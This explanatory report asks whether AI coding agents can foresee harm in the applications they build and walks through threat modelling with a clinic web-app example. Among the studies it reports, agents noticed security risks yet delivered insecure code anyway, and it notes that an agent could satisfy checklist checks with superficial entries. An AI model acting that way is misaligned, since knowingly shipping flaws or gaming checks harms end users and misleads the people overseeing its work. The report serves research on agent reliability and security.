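# Can AI Agents Reliably Foresee Harm from What They Build?

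## What it means for an agent to foresee harm

Harm anticipation means naming, before release, the ways a product could cause harm. Engineers who build aircraft, power plants and software describe what they plan to build, list what could go wrong, and change the design in response. In software security, they usually do this through threat modelling, a structured procedure for listing the threats to a system, often with a diagram of how data flows and a checklist such as Microsoft's six STRIDE categories. AI agents now build whole applications, often with little human review. If nobody else examines an application closely, preventing harm depends largely on whether the agent can anticipate it.

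### Agents and what they build

An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, such as a code editor and a command line, to finish a task. It reads the request, opens files, writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two common harnesses. An artifact is anything an agent produces that others will run or rely on, such as a patch to an existing program, a script, a system design or a complete application.

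An agent makes the most decisions when it builds a complete application. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) distinguishes AI-assisted programming, where developers stay responsible for design and review, from "vibe coding", where a user describes the wanted behaviour in ordinary language and the agent designs and builds the rest. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source vibe-coded applications, of which 96% were web applications and about 11% were live on the internet. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and took about eight days from the first saved change to the last. They infer from this pace that human review before release was unlikely. However, they did not measure review directly, and they kept only projects in which agents had written at least 90% of the code, so the sample leans towards projects with little human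 involvement.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61% and visible human participation in only 15.9%. In repositories with both agent and human contributors, people visibly took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans', so they probably weren't neglecting agents' work in particular. The records may also miss some review, because some maintainers read and approve a change without leaving a comment. Still, the records suggest that human review was often thin to begin with.

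Agents also increase the amount of code to review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code. 52% said they carefully review most or all of it, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. These are self-reports from a volunteer sample, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general picture.

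Good safeguards help a great deal when harm is reversible, so foresight may matter less in those cases. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends treating agent-generated software as possibly compromised and relying on isolation, staged deployment, monitoring and rollback, partly because a reviewer who works from the same materials as the builder may share the builder's blind spots. Rollback can restore a crashed booking page, but foresight still matters for harm that rollback can't undo, such as a stranger reading someone's medical letter.

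### Threat, vulnerability, hazard and harm

Suppose a small clinic asks an agent for a web application in which patients upload referral letters and staff read them. The agent builds a login page, an upload form, file storage and a list for the staff. Each letter has its own page, whose address ends in a number. The server checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the letter belongs to that visitor.

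The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in the artifact that makes a threat possible. A threat is a way someone could misuse or attack the system. Here, a patient viewing letter 1041 can read somebody else's letter by changing the number to 1042, which takes no skill. The harm is the damage that follows, such as an employer learning of a patient's psychiatric diagnosis. Deng and colleagues found a similar flaw in a live vibe-coded healthcare platform, which exposed a large volume of customer information through broken access control, meaning missing or faulty checks on who may see what.

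A hazard is a broader idea from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. A loss is anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as a leak of sensitive information. In the clinic application, the hazard is that people can read letters they have no right to see. The developer can control whether the application enters that state, but not whether a patient's former partner uses the same clinic.

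The handbook also warns against confusing a hazard with its causes. The server's failure to check ownership is one cause of the clinic hazard, but a shared staff password or a backup copy in a public folder would also be causes. An analyst who writes down only the first cause may stop looking for the others.

A hazard can lead to harm even when nobody attacks or misuses the application. For example, suppose a patient uploads a phone photo of an urgent referral in a file format that the staff page cannot display. The patient sees a thank-you message, the staff see nothing, and treatment starts weeks late. The hazard is that the application can accept a letter without showing it to the staff, and the harm may well be worse than that of the leak.

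Official security definitions blur these distinctions somewhat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) public glossary lists about twenty definitions of *threat*, most of them covering "any circumstance or event" that could damage an organisation or individuals through an information system. Its entry for *vulnerability* includes weaknesses that someone may trigger by accident. The narrower meanings make it easier to see when an analysis has covered the attacks but omitted the lost referral.

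### Foreseeing, finding and acting

When people say that an agent "catches problems", they may mean any of three abilities.

An agent foresees a harm before or during building. For example, before writing the letter page, the agent considers that patients could request each other's letters, so it includes an ownership check. It does this without anyone having mentioned a problem and before there is any faulty code to look at.

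Finding a flaw means identifying a problem in something already built. Someone gives an agent the clinic code and asks it to look for flaws, and the agent points to the line that fetches a letter by its number alone. The request itself gives the agent a hint about what sort of thing to look for.

Acting on a foreseen harm means changing the artifact, stopping the release, or referring the decision to a person who can make it. Writing a code comment that access control will be added later does not count.

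The best evidence that an agent can have one of these abilities without another is from Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* They searched 35 open-source projects for pairs of pull requests in which the second repaired a defect introduced by the first. One pair comes from Pytest, a testing tool for Python. A contributor changed how Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds one project's installed packages, so that it looked for a standard marker file. The change passed review, but 23 days later it emerged that environments made with conda, a package manager the original task had not mentioned, have no such file. As a result, Pytest was wrongly collecting tests from installed packages.

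Patel and colleagues gave agents only the first task in each of 212 such pairs. They then ran the tests from the first pull request to check whether the agent had completed the task, and hidden tests from the second to check whether it had avoided the later defect. Across eleven models, agents completed the task 60.7% of the time on average, and both completed it and avoided the defect 14.8% of the time. Five of the models, which had done both 19.9% of the time, repaired the defect in 91.2% of cases when they were instead given a description of it. These models could nearly always write the fix, so they seem to have failed mostly because they didn't recognize that their own change needed one.

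The foresight score also falls when an agent fails the original task, which lowers the scores of weaker models. That can't be the main reason scores are low, since Qwen3.8 Flash Next had the highest completion rate, 92.0%, and still scored only 20.8%. An agent can also pass the hidden tests by luck if its design happens to avoid the defect. Finally, the experiment measures foresight of defects, which is close to foresight of harm but not identical to it. Most of the defects are ordinary bugs, and Patel and colleagues labeled only five of the 212 as critical, the class that includes data corruption and security bypasses.

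An agent can recognize a risk and still fail to act on it. Deng and colleagues took 70 vulnerabilities from real vibe-coded applications, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and had agents build the same feature again under eight configurations. The flaw returned in 434 of 1,680 runs. In 90 of those (20.7%), the agent acknowledged the risk in its record of its work but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a recommendation attached.

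People have the same gap between identifying threats and acting on them. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. They found that follow-up on identified threats was mostly ad hoc and usually left to the development team. Later penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with permission, tended to reveal issues that the teams had never resolved.

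### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

To score an analysis, an evaluator compares it with a reference list, the set of threats or flaws that the analysis should have named. Each entry that matches the reference list is a true positive (TP). An entry that matches nothing real is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A real problem that the analysis left out is a false negative (FN), or miss. Two ratios follow:

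- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the named problems that are real
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real problems that the analysis named

Neither formula counts the things an analyst rightly left out, because there is no end to the problems that an application does not have.

Say that the clinic application has ten real problems, three of them severe, and that two agents each produce a list.

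| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Problems named | 8 | 25 |
| Real (TP) | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms (FP) | 2 | 16 |
| Missed (FN) | 4 | 1 |
| Precision | 6/8 = 75% | 9/25 = 36% |
| Recall | 6/10 = 60% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Severe problems named | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The short list is worse for the clinic, even though it looks more professional. If a person needs half an hour to check each entry, the long list takes eight and a half more hours to check and turns up two additional severe problems. In general, an entry is worth checking when p × L > c, where p is the chance that the problem is real, L is the loss if it is real and nobody fixes it, and c is the effort of checking it. If c is half an hour and L is 200 hours of repair work and calls to patients, an entry breaks even at a one-in-400 chance of being real. The builder spends the time on false alarms, while the patient bears most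 of the harm from a missed problem.

An agent still shouldn't list every possible harm. People pay less attention to repeated warnings, as Wu and colleagues note from earlier research, and they may not read a list of 500 entries at all. An agent that acts on its false alarms can also do damage. In one of Patel and colleagues' cases, an agent told to consider unstated edge cases avoided the later defect but also made clean-up changes that broke the original task. The clinic's agent might block every unusual file type to guard against malicious uploads, and so reject the photographed referral.

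### What "reliably" requires

An average score leaves out much of what a clinic would want to know. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. A reliable agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with changed conditions, signals when it is likely to fail, and limits how severe its failures are. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They studied agents carrying out tasks, but the same idea applies to foreseeing harm, where "reliably" means passing four tests.

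1. High recall on severe harms. Most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, so recall over all problems can look healthy while the worst ones go unnamed. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall average for this reason. There is some sign that the important cases are also the harder ones: in Patel and colleagues' experiment, the foresight score was 5 points lower for major defects than for minor ones, and it was 12.5% for defects that silently gave a wrong result against 18.5% for those that raised an error. The clinic's lost referral is a silent failure.

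2. A tolerable false alarm rate, meaning the share of named problems that are not real, or 1 − precision. What counts as tolerable depends on the stakes and on who has to read the list. Patel and colleagues' score does not penalise unnecessary defensive changes, so a high score there would not settle this test.

3. Stable results across repeats and settings. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that names the clinic's missing ownership check in five runs out of ten scores 0, and one that names it in nine out of ten scores 0.64. An agent that never names it scores a perfect 1, which is why stability means little without recall. For changed settings they divide the success rate under the new conditions by the original rate and cap the result at 1. If the agent names the flaw in 80% of runs when the request mentions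 medical records, and in 40% when it asks for "a simple upload page", the ratio is 0.5. Instability of this sort is common in practice: when Deng and colleagues ran an identical set-up three times, 22% of the triples contained both secure and insecure results.

4. Action on the result. The agent has to fix the problem, hold back the release, or get a decision from someone with the authority to make one. If it notes in the documentation that patients may be able to open each other's letters and then puts the application online, it fails this test, however good its list was.

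## How structured threat modelling works

An agent trying to foresee harm could follow written procedures that security engineers already use. These date back to at least 1999, when Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented STRIDE, according to the Software Engineering Institute. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises most of these procedures around four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it did a good job. Adam Shostack, who once ran threat modelling for Microsoft's development process, chose "working on" rather than "building" to keep a team focused on the part it is changing, and "go wrong" to avoid arguments about what counts as a threat.

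### What are we working on?

Analysts using STRIDE usually draw a data flow diagram, which shows where data enters a system, moves, is stored and leaves. The diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the designer's control), processes (running code), data stores (data at rest) and data flows (which carry data between the others). A dotted line marks each trust boundary, where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. Shostack writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements.

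The clinic application from the previous section needs 11:

- 2 external entities: patients and staff
- 2 processes: the upload form, and the letter pages, which include the staff's list of new letters
- 1 data store, which holds the letters and the user accounts
- 6 data flows: patient to upload form, upload form to store, upload form to letter pages (a notice that a letter has arrived), store to letter pages, letter pages to patient, and letter pages to staff

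Each flow here covers a request and its reply. The trust boundary runs between the people and the two processes.

The analyst looks for threats one element at a time, so the analysis misses threats in any element left off the diagram. Suppose an agent has just finished the upload form and draws only the patient, the form and the store. The missing ownership check is in the letter pages, so the analysis misses it. *Threat Modeling*, Microsoft's 2006 walkthrough of the method by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives a few rules that catch mistakes like this. Every store needs a reader as well as a writer, so a store of letters that nobody reads suggests the diagram is incomplete. Data can't get from a person to a disk without a process in between. Anything across a trust boundary should appear only as an external entity, because attackers don't have to use the software that the designer supplied.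 For example, a patient can type any address into a browser, so hiding the link to letter 1042 doesn't protect the letter.

A diagram that is accurate when the analyst draws it can also be out of date by release. Shostack recommends checking the final diagram against the final code, and lists automating that comparison as an open research problem. The practitioners Verreydt and colleagues interviewed had trouble even obtaining architecture documents. An agent has an advantage because it can read the code it has just written, but that code may not show how the hosting company has set up the storage.

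The analyst lists security assumptions alongside the diagram because they determine which threats to keep. For the clinic, the analyst might assume that browsers connect over an encrypted link, only the practice manager can create staff accounts, and the hosting company keeps the server software up to date. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had teams of master's students analyse a newspaper publishing system. One team assumed unlimited storage, so it left out some denial of service threats. Another assumed that other systems shared the storage, so it added some information disclosure threats. Teams also misread the assumptions in the assignment, so they reported threats to logs that the system did not keep.

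### What can go wrong?

The analyst then pairs each element with the STRIDE categories that apply to it. Spoofing means pretending to be another person or program. Tampering means changing data or code without permission, and repudiation means denying an action afterwards. Information disclosure means reading something without permission, denial of service means making a resource unavailable to the people who need it, and elevation of privilege means gaining powers reserved for others.

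The mapping in Scandariato and colleagues looks like this, with the clinic's numbers in the last two columns:

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | In the clinic | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | x | | x | | | | 2 | 4 |
| Process | x | x | x | x | x | x | 2 | 12 |
| Data store | | x | | x | x | | 1 | 3 |
| Data flow | | x | | x | x | | 6 | 18 |
| Total | | | | | | | 11 | 37 |

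The table summarises Microsoft's experience. Shostack explains that it focuses on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and that other organisations might want a different table. Microsoft adds repudiation for data stores that hold logs, since an attacker may want to delete the evidence. The table has no mark for "information disclosure by external entity", though Shostack points out that this would describe some privacy problems well. At the clinic, one such problem would be a receptionist photographing a neighbour's letter.

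A pair such as "information disclosure, letter store" is still too vague to act on. To make it concrete, the analyst works through a threat tree, a ready-made checklist that starts from one threat category and one type of element and branches into specific attacks. The standard catalogue has 12 trees, some of which refer to one another. For each attack at the end of a branch, the analyst asks whether it could work on this system, given the assumptions.

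Hernan and colleagues show why a checklist is useful even to experts. They analysed a system that collects sales figures from a company's sales staff, and discussed each data flow at length without considering replay, the resending of a valid message. Replay came up only when they turned to the tree for tampering with a data flow, whose first leaf concerns defences against it. Without those defences, a salesperson could submit the same sales twice and win a trip to Hawaii.

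For the clinic, the same walk might produce these five threats:

1. Information disclosure, letter pages: a patient reads somebody else's letter by changing the number in its address.
2. Spoofing, staff: the login page allows unlimited attempts, so an outsider guesses a receptionist's password and can then read every letter.
3. Repudiation, staff: a doctor opens an urgent referral, does nothing, and later denies having seen it. The application keeps no record of who opened what.
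4. Denial of service, upload form: a script uploads huge files until the disk is full, and the form starts to reject real referrals.
5. Information disclosure, letter store: a stranger downloads letters straight from the storage folder, without logging in.

The storage folder threat is real only if someone can reach the files without going through the letter pages, and the list above left out the assumption that nobody can. Some hosting services can publish a storage folder directly on the web. If the agent left that setting on, an ownership check in the letter pages would not help, because a stranger could open the files without visiting those pages. An analyst who takes the assumption for granted will probably dismiss the threat without checking the setting.

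The opposite problem is finding too many threats. Scandariato and colleagues counted every threat that applied to each element in the students' diagrams and found an average of 214 per team, which they call possibly unmanageable. The average diagram works out at about 47 pairs, which gives between four and five threats per pair. At that rate, the clinic's application, which has one form and a few pages, would produce about 170 threats from its 37 pairs.

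Analysts therefore use a shortcut called reduction. If a diagram has two or more elements of the same type, the analyst examines one and applies the result to the rest. If the analyst does this for every type, the clinic's diagram is reduced to one element of each type and 6 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 14 pairs.

Reduction can also hide flaws. Staff may open any letter, while patients may open only their own. If the analyst examines the flow from the letter pages to the staff and lets it stand for the flow to the patients, they never check whether a patient can open someone else's letter. Hernan and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, merging elements only when they use the same technology and sit inside the same trust boundary. In the clinic, that would merge the two flows that touch the store and remove just three pairs. An agent can work through 34 pairs more easily than a tired team can, so it has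 less reason to risk missing a flaw by merging elements, although somebody still has to read the output.

### What are we going to do about it?

STRIDE doesn't prescribe a format for recording threats. Scandariato and colleagues used misuse cases, which are short, structured accounts of how someone abuses the system, including where a defence could prevent or detect the abuse. Writing these took the students about as long as all the earlier steps together. An agent can write them with little effort, and the record is useful mainly because a later session or a human reviewer can check it.

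Each threat then needs a response, and Shostack gives Microsoft's order of preference: redesign the system to remove the threat, apply a standard defence, cautiously invent a special defence, or accept the risk in line with company policy. In the clinic, the standard defence against letter-number guessing is an ownership check. Replacing the numbers with long random addresses would be weaker, since anyone with a forwarded link could still open the letter. A redesign might be better than either, because patients uploaded these letters and presumably still have them, so the clinic may not need to show them to patients at all. Removing that data flow would remove both the threat and the code to be maintained.

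The mapping table and the threat trees don't rank threats, so an agent that works down the list may spend its effort on disk quotas before it reaches the ownership check. Microsoft once added a scoring scheme called DREAD, but Shostack objects that it adds up numbers without defining their scales, which can make a judgement look like a calculation.

Attack trees offer a better-defined way to compare attacks, at least when the values in them are sound. Where a threat tree is a general checklist, an attack tree usually describes one system. Its root is an attacker's goal, and the branches are ways to reach it. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, distinguishes OR nodes, where any one branch is enough, from AND nodes, where the attacker needs every branch. The analyst estimates a cost for each leaf and works upwards:

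- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest branch
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its branches

Here is a small tree for the clinic, with invented costs:

- Goal: read another patient's letter (OR)
  - Change the number in the address: £0
  - Log in as a member of staff (AND): £320
    - Find a staff user name: £20
    - Trick that person into revealing the password: £300
  - Bribe a receptionist: £5,000

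An attacker can reach the goal for £0, so the agent adds the ownership check first. The cheapest attack then costs £320. If the clinic also requires a phone code at every staff login, the cost of getting past the login rises to £8,000, and the staff route costs £8,020 in total. The attacker would switch to bribery and reach the goal for £5,000, so further spending on the login page would be wasted against this attacker.

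Schneier found the same pattern in a larger tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. People worried about the length of the encryption key, but recording the victim's keystrokes was far easier than breaking even the shorter key. The easiest attack also depends on the attacker. A patient's former partner may already know the password that a stranger would have to steal.

Schneier advises handing a draft tree to someone else to extend and repeating this, possibly over several months. Shostack (2014), in a book chapter also titled *Attack Trees*, warns that creating trees for general use is hard even for security experts. He suggests going back over each node to ask whether it could happen another way, and marking impossible attacks instead of deleting them, so that readers can see that the analyst considered them. He also shows that when a tree is written as an outline, it easily becomes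 unclear which branches are alternatives and which are all necessary. This matters for agents because they usually write outlines. A reader who mistakes the clinic's staff login branch for an OR node would put its cost at £20 instead of £320.

### Did we do a good job?

Some of the checking is mechanical. Shostack lists checks for whether the analyst has covered every category for every element and whether each threat has a mitigation. An agent could run these checks in seconds, but it could pass them with a poor analysis by writing one plausible sentence for each of the 37 pairs of element and category.

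Judging the content is harder, and Hernan and colleagues admit that there was no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality when they wrote. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, written by a group of practitioners, asks instead whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack accepts that this wording helps beginners but prefers his own, partly because teams can return to it over time and check whether penetration tests and incident reports reveal fewer problems. An agent that builds an application in one session and receives no later information about it gets no such feedback. Following the steps doesn't guarantee a thorough threat model either, since the students did so and still overlooked most of the threats that applied.

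Analysing every component may still miss threats to the whole system. Hernan and colleagues concede that they cannot prove a system is safe from spoofing by showing that each component is, and they note that threats often appear when people join systems together. For example, if the clinic's application started on an internal network, its login page might have been good enough there, but it would no longer be once someone connected the application to the internet, even if the code stayed the same.

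### Hazards without an attacker

All six STRIDE categories describe something an attacker or dishonest user does. Safety engineers do not start from such actions, and three of their methods are especially common.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and what would follow. For example, if the clinic's disk fills up, the upload form rejects letters, and if the letter pages crash, staff can't read them. FMEA is good at finding missing backups and missing error messages, whether or not anyone meant harm.

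Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) is a method for finding deviations from what the designers intended. The analyst takes an intention, such as "each letter reaches the staff list", and applies a set of guide words to it: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, and often early and late. "No" points the analyst to the photographed referral that the staff page can't display. "Part of" suggests a three-page letter that arrives with only its first page, and "other than" suggests a letter filed under the wrong patient.

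Both methods have difficulty when everything works as intended but the intended behaviour is wrong. The *STPA Handbook* gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a moving ferry do move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars even though no part of them had failed. Nobody could drive them off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

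System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) aims to catch such cases by treating safety as a control problem. The analyst models who or what controls each process, what actions each controller can take, and what feedback it gets. A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a particular context. This can happen in four ways: the controller doesn't take the action; takes it when it is unsafe; takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

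Suppose the clinic's staff list shows only unopened letters, so that a letter disappears from the list once anyone opens it. That is a common design for an inbox, and the agent might well choose it. The STPA chain could then run as follows:

1. Loss: a patient's illness gets worse because treatment starts late.
2. Hazard: the clinic holds an urgent referral that nobody is acting on.
3. Unsafe control action: the nurse does not book an appointment while an urgent referral is waiting.
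4. Constraint: the nurse must book an appointment for every urgent referral within one working day.

The analyst rewrites the unsafe control action as a constraint that forbids it, then asks how someone could come to break that constraint. Here, a receptionist opens the letter, the phone rings, and the receptionist closes the letter. The letter is no longer on the list, so the nurse later finds the list empty and concludes there is nothing to do. Every component has met its specification, and the nurse has acted sensibly on the information available. The fix is to keep each letter on the list until somebody records a decision about it.

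None of the 37 STRIDE pairs leads naturally to this hazard. Denial of service comes closest, but its threat tree covers someone making a resource unavailable, and this letter is still available to anyone who thinks to look for it. FMEA would miss the hazard because nothing fails. A HAZOP team might find it, but only if they had written down that letters should stay visible until someone deals with them. A team that had thought of that would probably have built the list differently.

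The *STPA Handbook* states that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson and Thomas, who helped pioneer the method, give no figures for this claim, so it calls for some caution. STPA can also produce an unmanageable list. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them. Ranking the entries is a little easier than in STRIDE, because each one traces back to a loss and the people affected can say which losses matter most to them.

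STPA's results, like STRIDE's, depend on the model of the system. STPA treats people as controllers, but the analyst has to include them in the model. An agent that models only the software it wrote will leave out the nurse and the receptionist, and will have no reason to consider what happens when the phone rings.

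## What human analysts catch and miss

People who follow these procedures mostly name real threats, but they miss many. Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE on student teams over three years. About four in five of the threats the teams reported were correct, but the teams found only about a third of the threats that applied. There is less evidence on professionals, and very little on whether the predicted threats are the ones that later cause trouble.

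### Students analysing a publishing system

The 57 participants were final-year master's students in computer science. They had studied software architecture and network security but had no practical experience with STRIDE. They attended three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, which is more training than most practitioners at Microsoft had. The coursework counted for about half their grade, so they had good reason to take it seriously.

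In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system from a research project with European news publishers. Journalists and editors use the system to prepare digital editions, subscribers read them, and advertisers place ads in them. The design had no login, access control, logging or encryption yet, so the teams had plenty to find. Most teams chose to analyse only part of the system, such as the part that subscribers and advertisers use. They started in a four-hour lab and had about ten days to finish at home.

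Two security experts scored the reports. They first decided which leaves of STRIDE's threat trees applied, which gave a reference list of about 60 threats. They counted a reported threat as correct if it matched a leaf, fitted the stated assumptions and described a realistic attack. If a leaf applied and the team gave no example of it, they counted it as overlooked. The experts worked separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed.

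The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 wrong ones, and overlooked 38.7. Precision averaged 81% and recall 36%, but the teams differed enormously, as these five show:

| Team | Correct | Wrong | Overlooked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53 | 15 | 2 | 78% | 96% |
| 6 | 38 | 5 | 22 | 88% | 63% |
| 4 | 22 | 6 | 38 | 79% | 37% |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 44 | 94% | 27% |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 52 | 53% | 13% |
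| Average of all ten | 21.1 | 4.9 | 38.7 | 81% | 36% |

Without team 9, average recall falls to 29%. Why that team did so well is unclear. It had five members, but so did team 8. It also had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, but across the ten teams diagram size had no clear link to the number of correct threats.

Team 8 had the highest precision. Someone who checked the 17 threats in its report would have found one mistake, but would not have learned that the team had missed 44 other threats.

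Teams spent 25.1 person-hours on average, and spending longer did not seem to help them find more threats. With only ten teams, though, a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. The teams found 0.9 correct threats per person-hour, or 1.8 excluding the time spent writing up the threats.

The teams overlooked more denial of service threats than any other kind, almost three times as many as they found. Information disclosure came next. Both categories have long checklists, with as many as 20 leaves for denial of service and 16 for information disclosure. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats in these categories that teams kept forgetting and found none. They had the impression that the number of threats on the checklists had overwhelmed the students. Teams raised the most false alarms about repudiation, roughly as many as the correct threats they found, and their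 descriptions were often too vague to show how the attack would work.

The students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. They typically rated the diagram and the mapping table as easy and the search for threats as of normal difficulty, and the researchers got the same impression when they discussed the results with them at the final exams. The researchers did not ask the students to estimate their own recall, so they did not measure this awareness directly. Teams that rated the search as harder found more correct threats, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Perhaps those teams had a better sense of how big the task was, or perhaps a thorough search feels harder. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) sets out a plan for experiments in which participants estimate what share of the threats they have found.

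In the third year, 16 students in four teams added login and access control to the publishing system before analysing it. Their diagrams were more than three times as large, at 47 elements on average, and they spent about 74 hours on the task. Precision was 76% and recall 31%. These figures are rough, because there were only four teams and one expert did all the scoring, but they suggest that recall can be low even when the system has defences.

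The third year also gives some idea of what people miss without a procedure. The teams wrote security requirements for login and access control before and after using STRIDE. The first time, all four neglected login, even though the assignment asked for it, and assumed that some form of it was in place. None of their access rules covered deleting information. After STRIDE, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious logins, and they considered how customers could tell the real system from a scam. STRIDE probably explains some of the improvement, but the students were also looking at the same system for a second time, and no comparison group tried again without STRIDE.

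### What the low recall means

The students had instructions to use the same threat trees that the experts scored them against, so they did not have to imagine the missing threats. They had to go through a list, decide whether each entry applied, and write an example. Their low recall is therefore better evidence of unfinished or mistaken checking than of a lack of imagination. An agent can go through 60 entries without getting tired, so it could beat the students on this measure without being any better at foreseeing a threat that isn't on a list.

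The scoring was lenient in that a team got full credit for a leaf if it gave an example anywhere in its diagram. This was because all the teams used reduction, letting one element stand for others of its type.

The experts' scoring also counted a threat as wrong if it matched no leaf in the threat trees, even if it was real. A clinic team that pointed out the lost referral, which no tree covers, would have lowered its precision. Incomplete reference lists generally cause this problem. The experts also weighted every threat equally, so recall does not show whether the teams missed mostly trivial or mostly serious threats.

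Finally, the participants were students working in teams on a single system. Scandariato and colleagues cite studies in which students did about as well as professionals at other tasks, such as selecting requirements. Those studies offer weak reassurance, because spotting threats probably depends more on having seen real attacks. A person working alone might also do worse than a team.

### Looking at pairs of components

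The students above used STRIDE by element, but analysts might catch more with STRIDE by interaction. In that version, the analyst examines two elements together with the data that passes between them, such as when a patient requests a letter from the letter pages. This may make the clinic's missing ownership check easier to see, because the flaw depends on who requests the letter.

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested the two variants in a controlled experiment. The participants were 110 students, who analysed a home monitoring system that warns owners of events such as smoke. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated it with 45 other students, nearly all in pairs, whom they assigned to a variant at random. The averages per team were:

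| | Original, by element | Original, by interaction | Replication, by element | Replication, by interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Wrong threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |
| Hours spent | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

The element teams did slightly better in the original study and slightly worse in the replication. Neither study found a statistically significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants perform about equally well, but the results did not support that either. The data are too noisy to determine which variant is better.

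Recall would be more useful for this comparison, but the replication did not measure it, and later papers disagree about whether the original study found a significant difference in recall. Mbaka and Tuma write that it did, while Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues write in *Finding security threats that matter* (2021) that it did not.

Scores were lower in the replication probably because the teams were smaller and had about two hours instead of four. Presentation also affected scores, because an unexplained threat counted as wrong even if its category fitted the element, and at least one team per variant listed many threats without explaining them. One pair reported 70 threats, of which 63 counted as wrong, and two other pairs reported nothing correct.

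The numbers also depend on who does the scoring. In *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, Tuma (2021) describes both building the reference list for the original experiment and assessing the students' reports against it. Someone else might have made some of those judgements differently.

### Professionals at two automotive firms

Experiments with professionals are uncommon. Mbaka and Tuma reviewed 15 replicated studies in software engineering and found that 73% used only academic participants. Scandariato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with seven professionals, but it compared two libraries of ready-made threats and found no difference in what they helped people discover.

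Tuma and colleagues tested a variant called eSTRIDE, which is meant to find the severe threats that analysts can overlook in ordinary STRIDE's long list. The analyst first marks which assets matter most and whether they mainly need confidentiality, integrity or availability. The analyst then follows only those assets through the diagram and skips threat categories that would not affect the properties they need. At the clinic, this might mean tracing a letter from the patient to the staff and looking mainly for ways that outsiders could read it. A wrong ranking can hide a whole class of threats. If the analyst marked availability as unimportant, the analysis would leave out an attack that stops referrals from arriving. Tuma and colleagues did not test the assumption that severe threats lie along the paths of important assets, though they saw nothing to contradict it.

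The study involved 15 people at two firms. At a truck maker with more than 100,000 employees, most participants had security training or considered themselves experts. The teams there analysed a way to update a truck's control unit from a phone app. At a smaller firm that develops autonomous driving, the participants rated themselves as security novices at best. They analysed a test rig that feeds simulated sensor data to driving components. After a day of training, one team at each firm analysed the system using STRIDE and another analysed it using eSTRIDE.

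| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Driving firm, STRIDE | Driving firm, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats among these | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Wrong threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Time spent | 3h50 | 5h10 | 7h00 | 5h45 |

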